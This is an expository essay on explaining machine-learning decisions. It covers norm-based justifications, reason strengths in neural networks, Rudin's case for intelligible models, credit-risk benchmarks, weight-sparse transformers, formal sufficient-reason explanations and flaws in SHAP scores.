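*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that gives explanations of this sort in conversation. In the test case, a robot shops for someone who wants glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. It has a rule to leave the shop with everything the person wants and a higher-priority rule against leaving with anything it hasn't paid for. No number of extra items can make up for a theft, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

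The user can ask which rules the robot follows, what it did and which rules it broke, and it says that it left without the watch. If she asks why it didn't leave with everything, the program constructs an alternative in which it does, compares the rules broken in each case, and replies that leaving with everything would have broken more important rules. She can then ask what the robot would have done in that alternative, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse. If she asks why it bought the glasses, it replies that buying the watch would have been just as good.

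As with MYCIN, these answers come from the rules the program actually uses. In an evaluation with human judges, the system did better than simpler variants on intelligibility, trust, and how well people understood the robot. Such judgments don't measure whether people would notice a wrong answer. Giving reasons is also easy in the shop, because the robot can predict exactly what each action will do. Elsewhere, its claim that an alternative was impossible would be only as reliable as its information about its surroundings.

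### Who supplies the rules

All these systems need someone to supply the rules and rank them. In a review of Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults*, Thomason (2012) argues that individuals have to learn their defaults, whereas a legislature can draft them, and he doubts that anyone has even the beginnings of a good theory of how this learning works. For example, if we meet a bird that can't fly, we need to know whether it counts against the rule that birds fly or is an exception to it.

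One reply is that a machine can learn the rules from corrections. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed this for agents that use Horty's logic, and Dargasz built a prototype in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). Its simulated robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge from which people sometimes fall into the water. At first the robot may ignore a drowning person. A "moral judge" then tells the robot that it had a reason to try to rescue the person, and the robot adds a default rule from "someone is in the water" to "rescue them". It learns priorities in the same way, for cases where it can't both rescue someone and avoid pushing someone off the bridge.

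In Dargasz's tests, the robot learned the rules and acted on them. But the judge was a program that followed rules, so the tests show only that a machine can recover rules somebody has already written down. Human judges would sometimes contradict one another, and the robot would still need to tell an exception from a mistake.

A second reply is that every system that decides mixed cases has to trade considerations off against each other. A neural network does this through its weights, where an applicant cannot find the ranking and so cannot object to it. Written rules may be crude or biased, but she can quote them to the lender when she contests a decision.

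Knoks and Slavkovik object specifically to fixed rankings. A child's welfare outweighs a dinner promise when the child is drowning, but the promise might matter more in other situations. Horty's logic can accommodate this because a priority can itself be the conclusion of a default. The lender might add that income ranks above a missed payment if the applicant has a year's savings. The applicant could then contest the grounds for the ranking as well as the ranking itself.

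Each such refinement makes the rulebook longer. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) expresses a common hope that recasting this kind of logic as argument makes it more transparent to people. In *Logic, Accountability and Design*, Cabalar and Pearce are doubtful about logic-based systems in general, because a real one may have so much code and so many steps that even its developer can't survey the reasoning behind a single result. They add that, because there are many rival logics, a designer should justify to users the choice of logic as well as the rules.

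The choice of logic also affects how long checking by computer takes. *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* shows that a program can draw all the conclusions of one simple logic of prioritised rules in time proportional to the size of the rulebook. Finding what every stable selection supports in default logic is much harder, and even with very simple rules, no fast general method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A lender that wants customers to be able to rerun its decisions therefore has a good reason to choose the simpler logic of prioritised rules.

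### Reading strengths off a network

The second formal treatment starts from a trained network and needs no rulebook. It rests on a theory by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, whose *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons* gives axioms for normative reasons for belief. Leitgeb takes these reasons to be facts that support beliefs with numerical strengths. When reasons don't overlap, their strengths add up.

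The theory represents the possibilities as a finite list of cases and a reason as a list of numbers, called a vector, with one number per case. A positive number favours its case and a negative number counts against it. Someone who begins with a probability for each case updates it as follows:

new probability of case k = e^(x_k) × old probability of case k ÷ total

Here x_k is the reason's number for case k, and the total is the sum of e^(x_j) × old probability over all cases j, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The odds of a proposition are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The strength with which a reason supports a proposition A is then half the natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old odds:

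strength for A = ½ log (new odds of A ÷ old odds of A)

If four cases are equally likely, updating on the reason (1, 1, −1, −1) multiplies the first two probabilities by e, about 2.72, and the last two by 1/e, about 0.37. After rescaling, the probabilities are roughly 0.44, 0.44, 0.06 and 0.06. The odds of "case 1 or 2" have risen from 1 to e², or about 7.4. Half the logarithm of e² is 1, so the reason supports this proposition with strength 1. The probability of "case 1 or 3" is still one half, because case 1 gains as much as case 3 loses, so the reason's strength for that proposition is 0.

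Adding numbers can represent cancellation if the cases are detailed enough, even though it looks like the simple weighing that Nair and Horty criticise. Suppose an applicant is either a bad payer or a good one, and her bank either made an error or didn't. The four cases, in order, are bad payer without error, bad payer with error, good payer without error, and good payer with error, and all are equally likely. A missed payment on her file fits every case except a good payer without an error, so we can write it as (1, 1, −1, 1). It supports "bad payer" with strength 0.28.

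The bank's letter favours the two cases with an error, so it is (−1, 1, −1, 1), and its strength for "bad payer" is 0. The two reasons add up to (0, 2, −2, 2), which supports "bad payer" with a strength of only 0.05. The letter removes most of the support that the missed payment gave to "bad payer", even though the letter alone is no evidence that she pays her bills.

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Levin Hornischer and Leitgeb apply the theory to a network's units, usually called neurons. They run the network on a chosen set of cases and record how active a given neuron is in each. They treat this list of activations as the neuron's reason vector. They interpret a group of neurons by adding up their vectors.

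They first tried this on a classic network that reads handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy. They sampled 1,024 labelled images not used in training and calculated how strongly each neuron supported propositions such as "the image shows a 3". Strengths were low in the early layers and higher in later ones. In the output layer, the neuron for each digit strongly supported that digit, and the other neurons counted strongly against it.

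Hornischer and Leitgeb then tested whether the strengths predict the network's behaviour. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in a 128-neuron layer that counted most strongly against that digit. They replaced each one's activation a with m − 3a, where m is the neuron's average activation. For every digit except 1, this changed the network's answer every time.

The reverse test, steering the network to a chosen digit, succeeded less often. Starting from images of other digits, they set the 20 neurons that most strongly supported the target digit to m − 5a and counted a success only if the network answered with the target. This worked about 60 per cent of the time for seven of the ten digits. The tests did not include a comparison with 20 randomly chosen neurons, so some of the earlier perfect scores may be due to general disruption of the network. The reverse test is better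 evidence because a random answer would match the target only about one time in ten.

They got similar results with a small language model that classified excerpts from film reviews. They reversed the five neurons that most strongly supported the model's verdict and set the five strongest opposing neurons to their averages. This flipped 97.9 per cent of correct "positive" verdicts and 98.6 per cent of correct "negative" ones, though a flip is easier to produce with only two possible answers.

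Networks can also learn to have stronger reasons in this sense. When Hornischer and Leitgeb rewarded the digit network for stronger reasons during training, its accuracy stayed the same and the harder intervention succeeded 60 to 80 per cent of the time for every digit. At one level of interference, the network also read 44.6 per cent of doctored images correctly, compared with 27.1 per cent for an ordinary copy. An alternative way of scoring the reasons raised the intervention's success rate well above 90 per cent for every digit but one, but didn't make the network more resistant to doctored images. A network can therefore do well on a measure of reasons without being more robust.

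### Whose reasons are they?

The interventions show that these neurons help to produce the output. On the functional view that Baum and colleagues defend, this makes them good candidates for carrying the network's motivating reasons. But Leitgeb's axioms describe how facts should affect a rational agent's beliefs, whereas a neuron's activation is an event inside the network. Graff requires that the network take this event to count in favour of something, and the method doesn't show that it does.

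The method also cannot distinguish between propositions that are true in the same cases, because the theory identifies a proposition with the set of cases in which it is true. If every horse photograph in the sample carries a watermark and no other photograph does, "this is a horse" and "this has a watermark" count as the same proposition, so any neuron must support both equally. To separate them, an investigator must already suspect the watermark and add photographs of horses without it.

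The size of a strength also needs careful interpretation, because in many networks we can double a neuron's activations and halve its outgoing weights without changing any output, yet its calculated strengths will generally change. A positive strength also doesn't mean that anyone should believe the proposition. The blog post *Nair on adding up reasons* makes this point about Bayesian measures of support, using the example of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Learning of the bias is some reason to expect heads, with a strength of about 0.2 on Leitgeb's scale if we had thought the coin fair, but it would be silly to believe on that basis that the next toss will be heads.

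An auditor could check the numbers with only the network, a set of labelled cases and one run of the network per case. Hornischer and Leitgeb did all their experiments on an ordinary laptop. When they trained the same design from three different random starting points, different neurons supported the digit 3, so the auditor would have to repeat the check for each new version of the network.

The refused applicant usually has no access to the network or the cases. If the lender told her that a certain neuron supported refusal with strength 2.4, she could not check the figure, even against her own records. She could, however, check with her bank if the lender told her that she had missed a payment in March.

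## Whether intelligible models are less accurate

A model is intelligible if a person can follow its whole path from input to output. A lender that chose such a model could explain its decisions to customers without mentioning neurons. The usual alternative is to keep an opaque model and add an explanation afterwards, as LIME does. An intelligible model doesn't need an explanation added afterwards, because a report of its own steps is faithful.

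Intelligibility comes in degrees, since a formula with three inputs is easier to follow than the same kind of formula with 10,000. A model can also be opaque merely because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of a new arrest, may be an example. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says the tool's documentation suggests that people could follow the calculation if the company published it.

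Many researchers assume that a lender pays for readability with worse decisions. Whether it does depends largely on the kind of data.

### A scoring rule and an additive model

A scoring rule awards whole-number points and adds them up. The toy lender's original rule can be written as a scoring rule that gives two points for a clean record, one for high income and one for low debt, and approves anyone with at least three points.

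Rudin prints a learned example, which estimates the risk of a new arrest within three years of a prisoner's release. It gives one point for two or more earlier arrests, another for a longer record, one for arrests under local ordinances, and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24. It subtracts a point for release at 40 or later. The total corresponds to a risk:

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
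|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which gives him a 73.1 per cent risk of arrest. If he were 30, he would score 1. Each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

A program called RiskSLIM chose these questions and points. It searches for the whole numbers between −10 and 10 that best fit past cases, with a penalty for every question the rule uses. The search is difficult. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary statistical model tends to give less accurate rules, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a rule by hand before the program helped him.

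An additive model replaces the fixed points with curves, one for each input:

score = base + f₁(missed payments) + f₂(debt) + f₃(income)

The program learns each curve from data, and a curve can rise, fall or level off. This matters for an input like age, because the risk of reoffending falls as people get older and then flattens out, which a straight line can't represent. Here is an invented model for loans, with a base of −2.0:

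| Input | Amount added to the score |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | None: −0.3. One: +0.6. Two or more: +1.5 |
| Debt as a share of income | Under 20%: −0.4. 20–40%: 0. Over 40%: +1.0 |
| Income | High: −0.6. Modest: +0.2 |

An applicant with one missed payment, heavy debts and a high income has a score of −2.0 + 0.6 + 1.0 − 0.6 = −1.0. The score is the logarithm of the odds of default, so her probability of default is 1/(1 + e^1.0), or 27 per cent. With a clean record her score would have been −1.9 and her probability 13 per cent. If the lender refuses anyone above 20 per cent, she can see that the missed payment put her over the limit.

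Each curve in this design depends on only one input, so if a missed payment is a much worse sign in someone with heavy debts, separate curves can't capture that. Developers can add a term for a pair of inputs, which a reader can still inspect as a grid, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs.

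### Rudin's argument

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use intelligible models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She objects to stand-ins, as Afroogh and colleagues later did, and also raises several practical objections. For example, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to allow for that separately, but if they can't see the calculation, they may not know that COMPAS leaves it out. COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error.

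Her own experience suggested that readability can improve accuracy. Her team tried to predict fires and explosions under New York's manholes from records going back to the 1890s. Switching between learning methods changed performance by at most 1 per cent. Readable models let the power company's engineers point out mistakes in the data and in the team's assumptions, and correcting those helped much more.

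She also reports that three rules do about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. This result counts against COMPAS, which courts pay for, but it is weaker evidence about machine learning because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin cites other studies in which standard learning methods also did no better than simple rules at predicting reoffending.

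### Why a simple model might be among the good ones

Rudin's key premise is that many different models usually fit the same data almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls the collection of such models the Rashomon set. If L(f) is the error of a model f on the training data, and L* is the lowest error of any model in the class under consideration, then:

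Rashomon set = all models f in the class with L(f) ≤ L* + θ

The analyst chooses the tolerance θ. If the best model misclassifies 20 per cent of cases and θ is one percentage point, every model that misclassifies at most 21 per cent belongs to the set.

A large set probably contains neighbourhoods of models that behave almost alike. If simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones, as a smooth curve can approximate a slightly wavy one, each neighbourhood contains a simple model. Under this condition, *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) shows that the set contains at least as many simple models as there are separate neighbourhoods that fit inside it.

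So the conclusion needs a large set and a good approximation, and neither is guaranteed. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) trace large sets to randomness in the outcomes. Two borrowers may have identical files, and one of them later loses her job. No model can tell them apart, and a complicated model fitted to such differences will learn accidents of the training data and do worse on new cases. Analysts therefore limit themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well.

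This mechanism is much weaker when the input determines the answer. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of a photograph of a chair, which always shows a chair. She accepts that complex networks dominate in vision and language for this reason, and limits her claim to noisy problems such as lending.

Some good examples supporting her view come from lending. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman in 2001 that his readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. In 2018 the company, by then called FICO, ran a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque credit model and explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model, which performed as well as the opaque ones and won a prize. But even when a good simple model exists, finding it may take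 skills and computing time that a small lender lacks.

### Fool's gold and honest trade-offs

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, agree with Rudin about explanations added afterwards, which they call "fool's gold". They imagine a law school that uses a small neural network to select applicants by undergraduate grade average and score on the LSAT, the American entrance test. The school explains its decisions with a straight line that closely approximates the network's curved boundary for average applicants. According to the line, a student with an LSAT score of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0. The network requires about 3.4, so she could reach 3.0, reapply and be rejected again.

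LIME would fit a new line near each applicant's own scores, which should describe her case better, but two applicants would then get different formulas for decisions that the same network made. Babic and Cohen compare this to a man whose date rejects him for being under six feet tall, and who later sees the same person with someone who is five foot eight. If the rule were published, the man and the applicant could both check whether they met it. For example, if the school admitted everyone for whom LSAT/100 + grades/2 exceeds 3.5, an applicant with an LSAT score of 170 could work out that she needs a grade average above 3.6.

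Their criticism is strongest against imitations of the network. The school could instead run the real network on her test score with different grades, and truthfully tell her that a 3.4 would have got her in. That wouldn't show her how the network combines the two numbers, but she could plan by it until the school updates the network.

Unlike Rudin, Babic and Cohen think that making a model intelligible sometimes makes it less accurate, and that people should openly acknowledge this. Intelligible models are a subset of all possible models, so the best intelligible model can't be more accurate than the best model overall. This is true, but Rudin can reply that when the Rashomon set is large, the difference is too small to matter. Babic and Cohen's law school example doesn't settle the question. The straight-line model misclassifies nine of 150 students and the network misclassifies six. But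 they generated both groups of students from bell curves, and if the groups are equally spread out, a straight line is the best possible boundary and the network's advantage would come from luck. Their better examples are images and genetic data, where a model may need millions of inputs that mean nothing individually.

The two sides are closer on policy than this suggests. Rudin raises the possibility of banning opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions, but only where an equally accurate intelligible model exists. Her weaker option would require sellers of opaque models to report how well intelligible methods performed. Babic and Cohen oppose a general ban because they think it would threaten innovation, and prefer a strong presumption in favour of intelligible models. They go further than Rudin on organ allocation and criminal justice, where they would accept a less accurate model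 so that people could see and contest the grounds for its decisions.

### What the cost is for tables

Recent credit data measure part of the accuracy lost by using intelligible models. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loans. Each method's score is the chance that it rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so guessing scores 0.5.

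The best older method was CatBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It scored 0.750. TabPFN-3, a neural network whose developers had pretrained it on artificial tables, scored 0.764. TabPFN-3 takes the lender's past cases as input along with the new application, so the lender has no separate rule that it could print. In further tests, Baesens and colleagues compared both with logistic regression, which is an additive model with straight lines instead of curves:

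| Test | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 750 loans | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| Large sets, 15% of borrowers default | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| The same sets, 0.25% default | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

The readable model does meaningfully worse in the middle row, which counts against Rudin's 2018 claim that logistic regression often does as well as anything. By 2025 she had conceded that many noisy problems need more than straight lines, and recommended additive models with curves or carefully optimised decision trees. Baesens and colleagues tested no additive model with curves, so their results can't show how much of the gap one would close. Their results do count against Rudin's statement that complex networks haven't made a dent in noisy problems "because they can't", since TabPFN-3 has a small but consistent lead over CatBoost.

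Logistic regression was better only at predicting the overall default rate. Its predictions were too low by an average of 0.08 percentage points across the 14 sets. TabPFN-3's were too low in every set, by an average of 1.42 points, though a lender could correct for this.

Other comparisons give only partial evidence. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen intelligible methods on 216 tables. Explainable boosting machines, which are additive models with learned curves, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting quantities. Methods designed to keep the model small took much longer to train. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* finds that additive models are still competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small tables. But opaque models are improving. In its developers'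 own benchmark of more than 100 business and health problems, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), the predecessor of TabPFN-3, beat boosted trees that had been tuned for an hour.

A lender that builds a good additive model therefore probably gives up a little accuracy. The lender can measure how much by testing both kinds of model on its own past loans.

### Readable networks for images and language

The columns of a loan table already mean something, but a photograph reaches the network as a grid of pixel values. Rudin describes image networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures. For example, a network may label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) takes this as evidence that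 Rashomon sets exist for images too. But an ordinary deep network still computes the features being compared, so a user can follow how the similarities are added up without knowing why two throats were rated as similar.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a language model's whole computation readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

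One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit still worked when the researchers froze the rest of the network at its average activity. When they disabled the circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed.

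Another circuit set the number of brackets that closed a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned from this that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Interpreting each of three circuits for simple tasks took a researcher roughly a day. The researchers hope to make sparse models as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020, and use what they learn to study stronger models.

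*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that a substantial fraction of the remaining non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary networks. But one weight can play different roles in many circuits, and explaining each weight doesn't show a user how the weights combined to produce a paragraph.

### Following a rule without knowing whether it is good

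Researchers trained an additive model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It was highly accurate on test cases, but its term for asthma lowered the predicted risk. A physician would find that odd, since asthma is a lung disease. The researchers checked and concluded that the asthma patients had done well because they received prompt, aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed such treatment could have sent patients with asthma home.

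The readable model made the mistake visible, and an expert could easily remove it by setting the asthma entry to zero. But recognizing it as a mistake required medical knowledge. A patient could have followed every step and confirmed the arithmetic without learning whether asthma ought to lower her score.

The Rashomon effect makes this harder for the refused applicant. Two models that are each wrong about 20 per cent of borrowers can disagree about as many as 40 per cent. She may be able to verify that the lender's rule refuses her, even though an equally accurate and readable rule would have approved her. She cannot tell from the rule why the lender chose it, so she would also have to ask which other rules the lender tried and how those rules classified people like her.

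## When some of the inputs are enough to fix the output

The applicant the toy lender refused had failed all three of its tests, but her missed payments alone would have been enough. Under the lender's rule, nobody with missed payments gets a loan, whatever they earn or owe. Logic-based explanation methods search for small sets of facts that fix an output in this way, and use a program to prove that they do.

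To state this exactly, let f be the model, v the applicant's file and S some of the inputs in the file. S is sufficient if

f(x) = f(v) for every possible file x that has the same values as v for the inputs in S

Her complete file is always sufficient to fix the output, so it is useless as an explanation. A sufficient reason must therefore also be minimal, meaning that if any input is removed from S, the remaining inputs no longer guarantee the output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls this an abductive explanation, the usual name in the field. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that could change the output if they took other values while the rest of the file stayed the same.

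### Freeing one input at a time

The standard algorithm, which Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, apply to neural networks, starts with the whole file fixed. It then tries to free each input in turn, which means letting that input take any value. If the output can't change, the input stays free. If the output can change, the algorithm fixes the input again at its original value. For the refused applicant, the result depends on the order:

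| Order | Input to free | Inputs still fixed | Is refusal certain? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | Income | Record not clean, debt not low | Yes | Free it |
| | Debt | Record not clean | Yes | Free it |
| | Record | None | No | Keep it |
| Record first | Record | Income not high, debt not low | Yes | Free it |
| | Income | Debt not low | No | Keep it |
| | Debt | Income not high | No | Keep it |

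The first order leaves {record not clean} and the second leaves {income not high, debt not low}. Both sets are minimal, although the first is smaller. A single pass is enough because if the algorithm could not free an input while more of the other inputs were fixed, it cannot free that input when fewer are fixed.

The applicant can work out the contrastive explanations from these two sets without looking at the rule again. The refusal stands as long as either set is unchanged, so she has to change at least one input in each. The smallest combinations that do this are {record, income} and {record, debt}, which agrees with the published rule.

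The same argument works for any model. If a set of inputs shares none with some sufficient reason, changing the set can't alter the output, because that sufficient reason still fixes it. If the set shares an input with every sufficient reason, the remaining inputs don't include a complete one, so they can't guarantee the output and some change to the set will alter it. The contrastive explanations are therefore exactly the minimal sets that share an input with every sufficient reason, and the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share an input with every contrastive explanation. Létoffé and colleagues trace this duality to Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults.

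Suppose a lender's secret rule refuses anyone who has missed a payment or lives in certain postcodes, and both are true of one applicant. Her missed payment is a sufficient reason, so the lender can truthfully cite it and never mention her postcode. But the only contrastive explanation is {missed payment, postcode}, because she would have to change both to avoid refusal. Every input that appears in a sufficient reason also appears in some contrastive explanation. An applicant who suspects her postcode should therefore ask for all the sufficient reasons or all the contrastive explanations, since a single sufficient reason could leave it out.

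### Handing the check to a solver

A person can check all eight files when there are three yes-or-no inputs, but 30 free yes-or-no inputs give more than a billion combinations, and an input like income has no natural limit on its values. Queiroz and colleagues describe how a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of constraints, can do the checking instead.

Researchers first write the network as equations and inequalities. In a common design, each neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the translation gives each neuron a yes-or-no variable for whether it is on. They then give a solver these constraints, the input values that are still fixed, and the requirement that the network output a different class. If the solver finds a solution, that solution is a case with the same fixed values and a different output, so the input that the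 algorithm was trying to free has to stay fixed. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the algorithm can free that input. According to Ignatiev's *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*, some solvers also write out their proof so that someone else can check it.

Each extra neuron doubles the number of possible on-off patterns. Checking an explanation can be hard even for simpler models. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) considers classifiers that are plain logical formulas. For some kinds of explanation, the time needed to check a proposed one grows linearly with the number of inputs, but for others the check is co-NP-complete, as hard as proving that an arbitrary formula has no solution.

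Queiroz and colleagues split the range of an input into slices and simplify the network within each, which cut explanation times by up to 40 per cent on deeper networks but often wasted time on small ones. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, first work out a rough range for every neuron. If the prediction holds even at the worst ends of those ranges, they free the input without calling the solver. This check never frees an input wrongly, but it misses some that don't matter, and those still go to the solver. The method reduced explanation times by up to 89 per cent.

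### Freeing many inputs together

A photograph with a thousand pixels can need a thousand checks, one after another. Testing every pixel separately, at the same time, and freeing all those that pass can fail, as the toy lender shows. Take an approved applicant with a clean record, a high income and low debt. She still gets the loan if we free only her income, because her debt is low, or only her debt, because her income is high. But if we free both, she may have a modest income and heavy debts, and the lender would refuse her.

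Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, get around this by adding up the worst that each pixel could do. Their program calculates how far the correct class is certain to lead each rival class on the original image, and the most that each pixel could help each rival. It can safely free a batch of pixels if, for every rival,

total possible gain from the freed pixels ≤ guaranteed lead over that rival

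They call this test a batch certificate. In one of their examples, the correct class leads one rival by 10 and another by 20. The first of three pixels could raise the rivals' scores by 2 and 8, the second by 7 and 4, and the third by 3 and 3. Choosing the largest batch is a hard problem, so the program takes the least dangerous pixel first, here the third. It can then add the first pixel, which brings the rivals' total gains to 5 and 11. Adding the second would bring the first rival's gain to 12, more than the correct class's lead of 10, so that pixel stays fixed.

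The leads and gains come from fast, pessimistic estimates of what the network can do. After each batch, the program tightens the estimates by limiting how many more pixels may vary at once, then tries again. The estimates are still pessimistic, so the final set can contain pixels that don't matter. Boumazouza and colleagues can remove those by passing the set to VeriX+, the leading exact method, which relies on the neural network verifier Marabou.

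They compared the methods on small networks that read handwritten digits or traffic signs. The table gives the average number of inputs in an explanation and the average time to find it:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
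| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues describe the gains as consistent, but the explanations for the fully connected sign network got longer. This can happen because minimal sets can differ in size, as the lender's two sufficient reasons did. They also report a speed-up of up to 25 times. That figure comes from the last row and compares the time FAME took to produce a set not yet shown to be minimal with the time VeriX+ took to produce a minimal one. In that row, the extra 131 seconds of checking removed no inputs on average and only confirmed that FAME's set was already minimal.

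The most ambitious test used a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, on pictures of 1,024 pixels. The exact method ran out of time or memory. One round of FAME freed fewer than six pixels on average, while repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. Boumazouza and colleagues give a lower average of 241 for the full procedure, but either figure leaves more than half the picture in the explanation.

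### Which explanations are hard to find

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) sets out how the difficulty of finding a sufficient reason depends on what we ask for. A program can quickly find a minimal sufficient reason for a decision tree, a model that applies a series of tests to the input and follows a different branch for each result. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. For neural networks, finding the smallest is harder still.

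Strict sufficiency can also make explanations too long, because a single rare combination of values is enough to force another input into the explanation. Many researchers therefore require only that the output stay the same with some probability, such as 70 per cent. This shortens explanations, but the deletion algorithm no longer works.

For example, suppose the toy lender refuses someone with a clean record, a modest income and heavy debts, and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. Freeing either her income or her debt lowers the chance of refusal to 50 per cent, so we keep both fixed. Freeing her record leaves refusal certain, so we end with {income, debt}. Yet her modest income alone gives a 75 per cent chance of refusal, which is enough. The other inputs looked necessary only because her clean record, which counted in her favour, was fixed when we tested them. A second pass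 would catch this, but Bassan and colleagues show that repeated deletion doesn't always reach a minimal set. Finding one is NP-hard even for decision trees.

Their main new result is that the problem becomes easier if the explanation is about the model as a whole. Such an explanation identifies inputs that are enough, on average over a fixed collection of past cases, to settle the output with a given probability. For any model that runs quickly, a program can find a minimal set of these inputs in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. A regulator might want that answer, but it doesn't explain the decision in the applicant's own case.

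The problem is even harder for programs that keep running and respond to a stream of events, such as controllers. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026) shows that checking a sufficient reason for such programs is PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

### Importance scores

A more popular kind of explanation gives each input a score for its importance. The best-known tool, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among the players. Suppose the values in a file are revealed one at a time while those still hidden vary at random. An input's score is the average change in the model's expected output when its value is revealed, taken over all possible orders.

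Létoffé and colleagues give a small model in which this goes wrong. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and produces these outputs:

| | Second input 0 | Second input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First input 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| First input 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the case to explain, both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. The first input alone guarantees this output, so changing the second has no effect. The average of all four outputs is 0.75. If we reveal the first input first, the expected output rises by 0.25 to 1, and revealing the second then changes nothing. If we reveal the second input first, the expected output rises by 0.5 to 1.25, and revealing the first then lowers it by 0.25. The first input therefore scores (0.25 − 0.25)/2 = 0 and the second scores (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, even though only the first is relevant. In a similar model with three inputs, the only relevant one scores 0 and the other two score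 0.083 and −0.5.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of inputs, there are yes-or-no models in which irrelevant inputs outrank relevant ones. It does not show how common such models are.

The SHAP score correctly reflects how learning an input's value should change an estimate of the output. Someone who knew only that the second input was 1 should raise her estimate. But a customer who sees a zero beside her income will conclude that her income made no difference to her result.

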